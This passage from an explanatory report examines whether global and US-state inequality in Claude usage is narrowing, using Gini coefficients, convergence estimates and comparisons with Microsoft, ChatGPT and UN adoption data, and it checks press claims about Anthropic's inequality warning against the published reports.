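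| B | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| D | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| E | 12 | 60% | 100% |

If all five countries had the same use per head, the running share would climb in equal steps of 20%, along a straight diagonal. Here the curve lies below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.25, so the Gini is (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A Gini of 0 means every country has the same use per head, and a Gini close to 1 means that one country has nearly all the use.

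Anthropic draws its curves from the Usage Index, which already adjusts for population, so every country has the same weight, whether it is India or Luxembourg. This makes the Gini a poor measure of inequality between people. For example, the fall in India's score between August and November affects about a quarter of the working-age people in the data but hardly changes the Gini.

### A stable gap between countries

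In the January report, Anthropic found the concentration of use across countries "essentially unchanged" since August, with no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Use became more even across US states, where the Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.32, but the top fifth of states still had about 40% of population-adjusted use.

Three months is too short to show that the gap between countries is permanent. At the pace Anthropic treats as typical of important 20th-century technologies, gaps shrink by about 1% a quarter. A Gini of 0.46 would fall by less than 0.005 in a quarter, too little to detect.

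Individual countries' use can also change while the Gini stays stable. Indonesia's score rose by a third in those three months and France's by more than a third, while Israel's fell by 30%. In the five-country example, suppose use per head halves in country A, one of the two lowest users, rises from 2 to 3 in country C and falls from 12 to 11.5 in country E. The Gini is still exactly 0.5.

### The forecast for US states

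If the Gini for US states kept falling by 0.05 a quarter, it would reach zero in roughly two years. Gaps usually close more slowly as they get smaller, though, so Anthropic also fitted a model in which every state moves towards a score of 1, the level at which its use matches its population:

> score this quarter = (score last quarter)^β

Taking logarithms turns this into a simple proportion:

> log(score this quarter) = β × log(score last quarter)

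The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a state's log score is its distance from parity. If β is 0.9, that distance shrinks by a tenth each quarter, whether the state started above 1 or below it. After n quarters, β^n of the original distance remains. Half of the original distance is gone after log(0.5) ÷ log(β) quarters, and 90% is gone after log(0.1) ÷ log(β) quarters.

| β | Basis | Half the gap closes in | 90% closes in | A score of 2 after one year |
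|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 17 years | 57 years | 1.95 |
| 0.89 | Estimate corrected for noise | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 1.54 |
| 0.86 | The same, weighted by population | 1.1 years | 3.8 years | 1.46 |
| 0.77 | Simple regression | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.28 |

The low end of the 2-to-5-year forecast comes from the simple estimate, and the high end comes from the corrected ones. "Equal" describes the result only loosely, because the gap never closes completely in this model. Washington, D.C., scored 3.82 in August and would still score about 1.14 after closing 90% of its log distance from 1.

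Anthropic called this pace roughly ten times faster than that of earlier technologies. The benchmark of 0.99 is based on research by Kalanyi and colleagues (2025), who found that hiring for jobs tied to new technologies took around 50 years to spread fully across the country. It isn't surprising that a chat product spreads faster, since opening a Claude account takes a few minutes, while new kinds of jobs need employers, trained workers and often new businesses. We can't tell from the product's spread how soon the jobs or profits will follow.

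### Noise that looks like convergence

Errors in the data can make states appear to converge even if their AI use hasn't changed. Suppose two states both have a true score of 1, but by chance the August sample gives one 1.1 and the other 0.9. The November sample has its own, unrelated errors, so both states will probably score closer to 1.

In the regression, this lowers the estimate of β:

> estimated β = true β × (true variance in August scores ÷ measured variance in August scores)

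Anthropic corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a second measure that predicts the August scores but has nothing to do with the errors in them. It used the mix of jobs in each state's workforce, and how closely that mix matches the tasks people bring to Claude. The method has two steps:

1. Predict each state's August score from its workforce.
2. Estimate how November scores depend on those predictions, instead of on the measured August scores.

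Which conversations happen to be sampled doesn't affect how many programmers live in Virginia, so the predictions exclude this random sampling error. With this correction, β rose from 0.77 to 0.89.

The corrected estimates are also less precise. A value of 1 would mean no convergence, and the simple estimate of 0.77 is clearly different from 1. The corrected estimate of 0.89 differs from 1 only at the 10% significance level, a lenient standard, and the population-weighted estimate of 0.86 isn't significantly different even at that level. After the correction, the evidence that states were converging was borderline, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out much slower convergence.

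Random sampling is probably not the main source of the noise. Errors would have to make up about 13% of the variance in the August scores to lower β from 0.89 to 0.77. The United States had roughly 200,000 conversations in that sample, or about 4,000 for the average state, so the typical random error is under 2%. Even a state with 400 conversations would have an error of only about 5%. Errors of that size account for less than 1% of the variance between states.

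Unless the correction is wrong, something else must have distorted the August scores. One possible cause is abusive traffic in Utah, where Appel and colleagues found signs of coordinated abuse behind the high August score. If that traffic had gone by November, the fall in Utah's score would look like convergence.

The correction can't remove distortions that are related to the workforce. One of these is the move of coding work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which isn't counted in the scores. Anthropic found that the share of Claude.ai conversations devoted to computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% between August and February. Suppose coding made up half of conversations in one state and 30% in another. An 18% drop in coding would cut total use by 9% in the first state and about 5% in the second, so the first state's score would fall by about 4% relative to the second's. With a β of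 0.89, a state's score would fall from 2 to 1.73 in six months, a drop of 13%. The move to Claude Code could explain a noticeable part of the convergence between states, though probably not most of it.

A more basic problem with the forecast is that its model has every state converging on the same score. That is doubtful, because use closely follows a state's share of computing and mathematical jobs, and those won't spread evenly across the country in five years. If each state is moving toward a level that depends on its own workforce, the gap will narrow for a while and then stop well short of equality.

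### February 2026: a wider gap between countries

The next data showed slower convergence between states. From August to February, the top five states' share of population-adjusted use fell from 30% to 24%. The top ten states' share fell from 40% to 38% after November. Anthropic now estimated that states would reach equal use in 5 to 9 years. If that again means closing 90% of the gap, β is between about 0.89 and 0.94. The slowdown could have occurred because states are heading for different levels of use, or because noise inflated the first estimate, since noise exaggerates the pace most over short periods.

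The gap between countries widened. The 20 countries with the highest use per head had 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Anthropic reported that the Gini had risen since August but did not give its value in the text. A summary of the full document, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), says it rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The summary also gives the Gini for US states as 0.37, 0.31 and 0.29 in the three samples. The January report gives the November figure as 0.32 rather than 0.31, so the second decimal place deserves some caution.

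The concentration of use across countries was essentially unchanged in November, so nearly all of the increase must have come in the following three months. Anthropic described use as "slightly more concentrated", which may understate the change, since the rise of 0.04 is almost as big as the fall of 0.05 between states that it had called "relatively large" in January. If the comparison covers about 117 countries, the average score in the top 20 rose from about 4 to about 4.5 times the average elsewhere.

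The number of conversations behind the figures barely changed, so random error is an unlikely explanation. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) count 114 countries with enough data in August and 117 in both November and February, with a little over 800,000 conversations each time.

Their counts may also explain why Australia's share of world use fell between August and February while its score did not. Only about 805,000 of the million February conversations have a country attached. Australia had 1.6% of all conversations but 2.0% of those with a known location, close to its August share of 1.9%. If Anthropic based the August share on conversations with a known location and the February share on all conversations, Australia's share hardly changed and the February scores are comparable with earlier ones.

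School holidays are a more serious concern, because coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. If holidays reduced total use by 5% more outside the top 20 than inside it, the top 20's share would rise from 45% to about 46.3%, which would account for more than a third of the reported increase. The effect may be smaller, because the gap didn't narrow between August, when many schools are closed, and November, when most are open. Comparing the same month in different years would remove most of the doubt.

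Advertising in the United States probably mattered less. According to Business Data Solutions, the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which brought in first-time users. But each country counts once in the Gini, so even a 20% jump in American use would have raised the top 20's share by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

The widening gap between countries is consistent with a broader measure of AI use. Microsoft (2026) found that the share of people using any generative AI product rose by 1.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.0 in the Global South between the first and second halves of 2025.

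Even the countries that fell behind probably used Claude more than before. Fan and Nguyen cite web traffic estimates of 149 million visits to Claude.ai in August, 176 million in November and 288 million in February. If conversations grew in line with visits, a country whose score fell by a tenth over those six months still ended them with nearly three-quarters more conversations.

### Growth in rich, middle-income and poor countries

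In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, Strauss doubted that the gap between countries was stable even in November. A Gini coefficient can look steady over a short period while countries grow at different rates, Strauss argued, and those differences add up over time. Excluding the Seychelles, Strauss found that Claude use between August and November grew by 26% in the median high-income country, 22% in the median low-income country and 14% in the median middle-income country.

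These are gains relative to other countries, since the sample size is fixed. All three medians can be positive because some countries with a lot of use, including India, Japan and South Korea, declined relative to others.

Scores fell in seven of the eleven high-income countries whose August and November scores appear earlier, including Israel, Singapore and Australia. For the high-income median to be 26%, scores in most other high-income countries must have risen quickly, and nearly all of these countries started lower. So scores fell at the very top of the ranking while the typical high-income country moved further ahead of the typical middle-income one. The first change lowers the Gini and the second raises it, which is how the Gini can stay the same.

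The different growth rates would have had only a small effect on the Gini over three months in any case. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* gives high-income countries an average Usage Index of 2.02, with every other income group below 1. Three equal-sized groups of countries with scores of 2, 0.7 and 0.2 would have a Gini of 0.41. If every country grew at the median rate Strauss found for its group, the Gini would rise by only about 0.01 in a quarter, but would reach 0.46 after a year. Strauss was right that a steady Gini over three months is little comfort, and the February data moved in the direction Strauss feared.

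Scores in low-income countries grew almost as fast as in high-income ones (22% against 26%), and faster than in middle-income ones. The difference between 22% and 26% could easily be chance, since each group has about 38 countries and many scores moved by 15% or more in either direction. The slower growth of middle-income countries is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single quarter, and Strauss called the comparison "by no means conclusive".

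### Is use spreading within countries?

A country can also catch up by using AI in a wider range of jobs. Fan and Nguyen measure this with a concentration index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the time people save with AI goes disproportionately to well-paid occupations. In February the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where almost all the estimated time savings were in professional work. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November, and in 53 of 110 between November and February.

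That is a sign of wider use, but Anthropic's privacy thresholds make it hard to interpret for countries with few users. About 29% of the February conversations with a known country had no task attached, mainly because of these thresholds. In a small sample, only the most common tasks, such as fixing software, are likely to clear the threshold. An index near 1 may therefore partly reflect what Anthropic withheld, and it could fall simply because the country's sample grew. In about a quarter of the countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow through all three samples, the index did not change, because every conversation they could classify belonged to the same broad occupational group.

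Fan and Nguyen also found that the index fell by about 0.004 to 0.006 more per quarter in countries where English is an official language. At that rate, such a country would need more than a decade to gain a quarter of a point on the others. The researchers suggest the difference arises because AI models have more information about the laws, school curricula and business practices of countries that write them down in English.

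Figures for the gap between countries stop in February 2026. The main text of the June edition has no new Gini or top-20 share, and Fan and Nguyen's July paper also ends with the February sample. Anthropic did begin publishing monthly totals with the June edition. Data for August 2026 could be compared with August 2025 with less distortion from holidays, provided Anthropic separates ordinary chat from the Cowork conversations it has since added.

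## Does the same gap appear in other AI tools?

Low Claude use in a country doesn't necessarily mean low AI use, because people there may use ChatGPT, a local chatbot or a free Chinese model instead. Other measures also show less AI use in poorer countries, but their estimates of the gap range from less than twofold to about fiftyfold. Much of that range comes from differences in what each source counts. Microsoft estimates how many people use any AI tool, while Anthropic counts how often people use Claude.

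### What the Claude figures leave out

Claude scores are a poor guide to general AI use among rich countries, where the choice of product clearly matters. ChatGPT is the dominant consumer AI product outside China, as Strauss pointed out in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the paper behind Microsoft's estimates, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any of 19 AI services. In the first half of 2025, the share was 41% in France and 34% in Israel, yet Israel's Claude score that August was more than three times France's. The Gulf states use Claude much less than expected for their incomes, but the United Arab Emirates has the highest share of AI users in the world on Microsoft's measure.

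Some people in poorer countries may use free Chinese models, which Anthropic's data doesn't cover. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek has 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese firms have helped it reach African users.

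DeepSeek is unlikely to account for most of the gap, though. If it had 20% of the market in an African country and 5% in a European one, counting it would raise measured AI use by 25% in the first and about 5% in the second. A tenfold gap would then shrink to about 8.4 times.

The largest omission from Anthropic's data is China, which has about 975 million working-age people, nearly a fifth of the world's total. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of them using AI rose from 8% to 20% in the months after DeepSeek launched its new model in January 2025, while the US share stayed at around 25%. This may be the biggest case of a poorer country catching up. Microsoft's data on China are also incomplete, so the 20% is uncertain.

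Adding China would change the gap between rich and poor countries much less. China averaged 15.4% over the whole period, almost the same as Brazil, and the two countries have similar incomes. If Microsoft counts China in the Global South (roughly, the world's developing countries), leaving it out would lower the South's early 2025 average only from 13.1% to about 12.4%.

### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

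Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. It checks how many of their users visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek, ignoring anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. It then adjusts for how many people have a computer:

> share using AI on a computer = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer

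To include phones, Microsoft multiplies the result by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. It then subtracts an estimate of how many people use AI on both.

Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and 25% of its people have a computer. Then 40% × 25% = 10% of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 15% of people use AI on a phone. It also assumes that using AI on one device is unrelated to using it on the other, so 10% × 15% = 1.5% of people do both. The final estimate is that 10 + 15 − 1.5 = 23.5% of people use AI.

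In countries where most people go online by phone, most of the estimated use is on devices that Microsoft doesn't observe. If people who only have a phone use AI less than people with computers, the estimates for poorer countries are too high.

Two other steps probably make the gap look smaller than it is:

- **A minimum for computer ownership.** Microsoft gives the country with the fewest computers per person a value of 0.1 and countries near the top a value of 1. If the real numbers were 2 and 100 computers per hundred people, a fiftyfold gap would become a tenfold one.
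- **Blending with the world average.** Where few people share diagnostic data, mainly in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global one. A country with half the average sharing rate gets half of its figure from the global average. This probably lowers the estimates for some rich countries.

Other choices could have the opposite effect. Microsoft's list of services leaves out Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, and includes Meta's AI website but not the assistant inside WhatsApp. Microsoft also replaces unusually high ratios of mobile to desktop traffic with a regional average, which could hide AI use in countries that rely heavily on phones.

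Microsoft has too little data to estimate 36 of the 147 economies separately, so it uses a regional average for them. Tanzania, Ethiopia, Uganda and five of their neighbours all have the same figure, 6.37%. The 36 include many of the world's poorest countries, so the estimates are least reliable where the gap is probably widest.

### A smaller gap in users than in conversations

AI use follows income about as closely in Microsoft's data as in Anthropic's. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by GDP per head and by share of AI users. But use rises much less steeply with income in Microsoft's data. Leaving out the regional averages, the share of people using AI is typically about 8.5% in countries with a GDP per head below $3,000, and about 35% in those above $40,000. The share of users rises about fourfold while income rises nearly fortyfold, an elasticity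 of about 0.4. The elasticity for Claude use is 0.7, which would predict about 12 times the use for the same difference in income.

The difference between the two measures is larger still for some individual countries:

| | Share of people using AI, early 2025 | US share compared with this country's | US Claude score compared with this country's, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16.7% | 1.6 times | 8 times |
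| Brazil | 15.6% | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| India | 14.2% | 1.9 times | 17 times |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 2.3 times | 8 times |
| Nigeria | 8.7% (regional average) | 3 times | 16 times |
| Tanzania | 6.4% (regional average) | 4 times | about 120 times |

An American is about twice as likely as an Indian to use AI but has 17 times as many conversations with Claude. If both figures are right, the average AI user in India has about a ninth as many Claude conversations as one in the United States. Either Indian users use AI less often, or they mostly use something other than Claude. Microsoft's data can't show which, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with AI all day.

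### Most users live in developing countries

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* warns of growing inequality between countries. It reports that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5% in many low-income ones.

Most users can live in developing countries even though use per head is much lower there, because most people live there. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of people using AI at 27.5% in the Global North, 15.4% in the Global South and 17.8% worldwide. For the world average to come out at 17.8%, about 80% of working-age people must live in the South. Out of every 100 working-age people in the world:

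- 80 live in the South, and 15.4% of them, or about 12.3 people, use AI.
- 20 live in the North, and 27.5% of them, or 5.5 people, use AI.

The South therefore has about 69% of the users, although someone in the North is 1.8 times as likely to be one.

That 69% is very close to UNDP's figure, but it is probably not independent confirmation. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also gives a total of 1.2 billion users, so UNDP may have taken its numbers from Microsoft. The total looks high. Microsoft's rate for early 2025 was 15.1%, or about 800 million of the world's 5.3 billion working-age people. That rate gives 1.2 billion users only if it applies to people of all ages.

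The average for the South also obscures how low AI use is in the poorest countries. China, India and Brazil all have shares of around 15%, and China and India have such large populations that they keep the average near that level. UNDP's 5% is a better guide to low-income countries. "Two in three" isn't typical of rich countries either, since only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have shares above one half in Microsoft's data.

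### Does Claude overstate the gap?

Data on Claude use greatly overstates the gap between countries in how many people use AI, if Microsoft's estimates are even roughly right. It probably doesn't overstate the gap in how much they use it, because the gap in ChatGPT use is about as large.

The World Bank researchers Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, compared visits to ChatGPT per internet user in May 2025. High-income countries had about 3 times as many as upper-middle-income countries, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and nearly 50 times as many as low-income countries. The average Claude score in high-income countries, 2.02, can be compared with individual countries in the same way:

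| Income group | ChatGPT visits per internet user: high-income countries compared with this group | Claude use per head: high-income average compared with single countries |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | 3 times | Brazil 3, Indonesia 4, Mexico 5 |
| Lower-middle | 8 times | India 9, Nigeria 9, Tanzania about 70 |
| Low | nearly 50 times | Madagascar 16 to 29 |

Except in Tanzania, the gaps in Claude use are close to the gaps in ChatGPT use or smaller. The comparison is only rough, because a handful of countries can't represent whole income groups. But it suggests that people in poorer countries aren't simply choosing ChatGPT over Claude, since the ChatGPT gap should then be much smaller than the Claude gap.

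The ChatGPT figures understate the gap because they cover only people who are online. Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access, compared with about 90% who are online in the Global North. Counting everyone would widen a fiftyfold gap to more than 150-fold.

The fiftyfold figure may be too high. The researchers used website traffic, which may miss people who use ChatGPT through its phone app, and phones are the main way to get online in poorer countries. Mahler and colleagues also note that people in different countries use different AI platforms, and that ChatGPT is less present in China. But China is an upper-middle-income country, so this can inflate only the threefold gap, not the fiftyfold one.

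Microsoft's data on people who are online point to a much smaller gap. In the 15 least connected countries that have their own estimates, Misra and colleagues found that 23% of internet users used AI, slightly more than the 20% in other countries. For this to fit with the ChatGPT figures, AI users in richer countries would have to visit fifty times as often as those in poorer ones. That is hard to believe, so at least one source must be inaccurate, or the two must cover different countries.

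Both are probably true. Pakistan, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire are among the 15, and none of them is a low-income country. Microsoft has only regional averages for many of the poorest countries, which can produce absurd results. For Burundi, dividing the East African average by the country's small share of people online implies that 55% of its internet users use AI, a higher share than in Norway.

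The gap in total AI use between high-income and lower-middle-income countries is therefore likely to be closer to the eight- or ninefold gap found for ChatGPT and Claude than to the roughly twofold gap in users. The gap is larger for low-income countries, but neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has enough data there to estimate it reliably.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft has reported a wider gap in every period since early 2025. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026.

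| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North compared with South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 times |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 times |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 times |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 times |

The share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Because the North started higher, these similar growth rates widened the gap in percentage points by more than a quarter, while the ratio between the two shares hardly changed.

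Microsoft stated that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast as in the South in early 2026. That is true in percentage points, with a gain of 2.8 against 1.3. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. By that relative measure, the South grew slightly faster in the following quarter (5.2% against 4.7%), though rounding alone could explain the difference.

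The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. In Microsoft's January report, the ten countries that gained the most points in late 2025 were all high-income. In its May report, Microsoft ranked countries by percentage growth since the first half of 2025, and the top fifteen included Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and Cambodia, each with growth of about 25% or more. South Korea led both lists. No country in Africa, the region with the lowest use, was among the fifteen.

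OpenAI's data suggest the relative gap in ChatGPT use was narrowing in 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found higher growth rates in lower-income countries. That doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's finding of a wider gap. If use rises from 2% to 4% in a poor country and from 30% to 40% in a rich one, the gap grows from 28 points to 36, while the ratio falls from 15 to 10.

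| Source | What it counts | Size of the gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai conversations per working-age person | High-income countries about 10 times poorer ones | Stable to November 2025, wider by February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Share of working-age people using AI | North 1.8 times South | Wider in points, nearly flat as a ratio, to June 2026 |
| Mahler and colleagues | ChatGPT visits per internet user | High-income countries nearly 50 times low-income ones | One date only, May 2025 |
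| OpenAI | Growth of ChatGPT use | Not a measure of level | Faster growth in lower-income countries |
| UNDP | People using AI | Up to two in three, against close to 5% | One date only |

The sources all show that people in poorer countries use AI less, but they differ on whether those countries are catching up. Microsoft's figures are the most recent and cover the most products, so the best current estimate is that the ratio between usage rates in the Global North and South is roughly constant. The share of people in the South who use AI rose by about 3 percentage points in a year. At that pace, it would take about two more years to reach the North's early 2025 level.

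## What did Anthropic warn, and how did the press report it?

Anthropic published its clearest warning about inequality between countries in September 2025, four months before the *Financial Times* reported such a warning in a headline. In the January report, the company only asked whether AI would narrow or widen the gap. The warning that news outlets repeated in January came from an interview with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of both reports.

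### Three versions of the warning

In September, Anthropic cited electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing as a historical precedent. They brought in modern economic growth, but living standards around the world diverged widely in the same period. The company said that if countries that use AI heavily also get larger productivity gains, the benefits may concentrate in regions that are already rich, "reversing growth convergence seen in recent decades". Growth convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, which narrows the income gap.

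In the January report, Anthropic wrote that the differences in use between countries raise "questions about whether AI will narrow or widen international economic gaps", but it gave no explicit warning about inequality. It came closest when it wrote that countries with better-educated populations may be "better positioned to benefit from AI", however much they use it.

According to The Hans India's *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Enters India*, McCrory told the *Financial Times* that if productivity gains arise in places that adopt AI early, "you could see a divergence in living standards".

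| | Condition | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | Countries with high use get larger productivity gains | Gains concentrate in rich regions, and poorer countries may stop catching up |
| January 2026 report | None | AI may narrow the gap or widen it |
| McCrory, January 2026 | Gains arise where people adopt AI early | Living standards diverge |

Anthropic had already used the phrase "divergence in living standards" in September, to describe what happened in the age of electrification. McCrory was probably restating that argument rather than announcing a new result. The gap in Claude use had not changed between August and November, so the November data did not justify a stronger warning.

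Some outlets had also covered the September warning. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* quoted it in full under a mild headline. Chang and Hsiao wrote in *AI divides world into haves and have-nots, Anthropic study reveals*, for the technology outlet DIGITIMES Asia, that high-income countries and skilled professionals were "gaining the most", although Anthropic had measured who used Claude rather than who gained from it.

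### How the January story spread

Hammond, Criddle and Murray reported McCrory's remark in *Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns*, published in the *Financial Times* on 15 January, the same day as Anthropic's report. "Greater use" is accurate for Claude, which people in rich countries use more, but the phrase doesn't indicate whether the gap is growing.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Expansion Warned to Deepen Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* summarised the story and quoted a second remark by McCrory, that market forces alone "may not be sufficient to drive high enough adoption rates". The newspaper also linked the story to a Microsoft report of 12 January that found a widening gap between the Global North and South.

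By 17 January, the American technology site Gizmodo had run an article headlined *Anthropic (an AI Company) Warns That AI Will Worsen Inequality*. The headline changed McCrory's "could" to "will" and left out the condition that the productivity gains would have to happen first. The article was nevertheless the most sceptical of the group. Gizmodo doubted that the gains would happen, citing an MIT study in which 95% of businesses that had invested in generative AI had yet to see a net return. It added that American workers had nearly doubled their productivity in half a century without a matching rise in wages.

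Gizmodo also attributed the expected inequality to the cost of AI and the infrastructure it needs. In the January report, Anthropic mentioned ability to pay and constant internet access only as possible reasons why people in different countries use Claude for different things.

Indian coverage of the report was partly about Anthropic's expansion. According to ICAI's *Anthropic Appoints Irina Ghose as Managing Director for India*, the company announced the appointment on 16 January, the day after the report came out, and was preparing to open its first Indian office, in Bengaluru (Bangalore). The Hans India ran two very similar articles that tied the warning to the new office. One of them, *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality*, described India as poised to benefit from AI but facing the challenge of sharing the gains.

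Both articles quote a passage from the January report with "[educational]" in place of Anthropic's word "coursework". The newspaper probably took the passage from another article, most likely the one in the *Financial Times*, rather than from the report. Such second-hand reporting would help explain how some of the errors spread.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* followed the report more closely. It described both samples correctly and gave Anthropic's productivity estimates with and without the adjustment for failed tasks. But it attributed the warning about inequality to the report, although Anthropic had left the question open. It also suggested a second divide, within India, between people who can use AI effectively and people who can't.

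### Checking the claims against the report

Several claims recur in these articles that the January report doesn't support.

| Claim | Reported by | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries are adopting AI faster | Gizmodo, The Hans India | The gap in use was stable from August to November 2025 |
| The gap is in the use of "AI" | All five outlets | The gap is in the use of Claude |
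| The country comparison includes business customers | Gizmodo, The Hans India | The country figures cover only Claude.ai |
| Better-educated users gain more | The Asia Business Daily, The Hans India | Time savings were larger for tasks with more sophisticated prompts |
| People in poorer countries rely on the free plan | The Hans India | Anthropic suggested this as a possible explanation, without figures |

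The first claim is true in one sense. Nobody used Claude before its release in March 2023, so the countries that now use it most must have adopted it faster on average since then. But Gizmodo and The Hans India described a gap that was still growing. In the January report, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no evidence that low-use countries are catching up", and in the same sentence that it saw none that "high-use countries are pulling away". The two outlets relied on the first half of that finding and left out the second, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quoted both.

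Microsoft's report may have added to the confusion. It did find that the gap between North and South was widening in percentage points, though not as a ratio, and several of the articles mention the report just after Anthropic's findings. A journalist who read the two reports together could easily have applied Microsoft's result to Claude.

Anthropic's own wording contributed to some of the other errors. The company calls its measure the "AI Usage Index" and often writes about "AI adoption", though the data cover only Claude. Treating Claude use as AI use does limited harm here, because other sources also find less AI use in poorer countries.

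The claim about business customers has a similar origin. Anthropic calls its API sample "enterprise data" in a footnote, because most of that traffic comes from businesses. Gizmodo misreported this as a million conversations with "the Enterprise version" of Claude. The error gives readers too much confidence in the warning, because it suggests that Anthropic compared how businesses in rich and poor countries use Claude, when none of the API records includes a country.

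The claim about education rests on Claude's estimates of the reading level of prompts. On Claude.ai, tasks with prompts at a high school level (12 years of schooling) were sped up 9 times on average, and those with prompts at a college level (16 years) were sped up 12 times. These figures describe tasks rather than users, so a surgeon who asks for a pancake recipe in plain words gets a low score despite being highly educated. Anthropic also blurred this distinction when it wrote in the introduction that it had measured performance "by user education".

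African Tech Roundup's *After the launch party*, an opinion piece, took the point about skills further. It described AI as "skill-locked", meaning that people who can't write a sophisticated prompt can't get much value from it. Its evidence was that the reading levels of prompts and replies closely match, but that doesn't show that the replies to simple prompts are less useful. The piece called this link "the correlation Anthropic doesn't dwell on", but Anthropic gave it its own heading in the January report and returned to it in the chapter's conclusion.

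The Hans India reported one of Anthropic's figures as a forecast, saying the company expected AI to soon be involved in at least 25% of the work in about half of all occupations. Anthropic had written that 49% of jobs had already reached that level, meaning only that at least a quarter of their tasks had appeared in its data on Claude. The 49% is also a poor guide to how quickly AI is spreading through workplaces, because it combines all the reports so far and counts tasks that appeared only once.

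### Was the *Financial Times* headline fair?

Ilan Strauss objected to the headline six days after it appeared, arguing in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* that the January report does not support a claim about deepening inequality. Strauss called McCrory's remark "altogether reasonable" as a comment on future risks, but thought the newspaper had made too much of it. The newspaper also reproduced a chart showing more use of AI for homework in poorer countries and more personal use in richer ones, and Strauss could not see what that had to do with inequality between countries.

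Strauss said the report has no estimates of productivity or growth by country, no estimates of wages, output or investment, and no model of how AI spreads. Strauss therefore called the claim that living standards will diverge "a hypothesis in search of evidence". In a longer analysis, Strauss wrote more mildly that the research "does not provide much evidence" on whether AI will bring incomes closer together.

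The list is slightly too sweeping. Anthropic did estimate that AI could add 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, depending on the sample and on whether failed tasks count. It also modelled the spread of Claude between US states. But both exercises cover only the United States. A claim about divergence would need to compare the gains between countries, such as Denmark and Nigeria, and the report doesn't do this, so Strauss's main objection stands.

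Strauss says the *Financial Times* got in touch after he alerted it to the problem. He credits the newspaper for this but mentions no correction.

There is still a good case for the headline, and a reader who took it to mean that Anthropic was worried about inequality would have been right. McCrory, the company's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, gave the warning in an interview, and a newspaper can report that even if the document doesn't contain the same warning. "Risks deepening" is also a fair summary of "could". Anthropic had published a fuller version of the warning in September, which Strauss's essay doesn't mention.

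Many readers would also have assumed that the new data had prompted the worry, because the headline was about rich countries' greater use of AI and appeared on the day of a data release. The headline is misleading on that point. The new country data showed that people in rich countries still use Claude more, by about as much as in August.

### The gap widens and the story changes

The next report, in March 2026, did contain evidence of a widening gap, which some of the January articles had wrongly attributed to the earlier report. The top 20 countries' share of use had grown, but Anthropic (2026) introduced this finding in the summary with the milder words "Inequality in global usage has persisted".

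Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* focused on a different inequality. It reported that the real divide was between experienced AI users and newcomers, citing Anthropic's finding that long-standing users had more success with Claude. Axios described this as a skills gap "hardening into a class gap in real time". It also reported Anthropic's caution that the early users may have been more sophisticated from the start, which would make it difficult to justify the claim that the gap was hardening.

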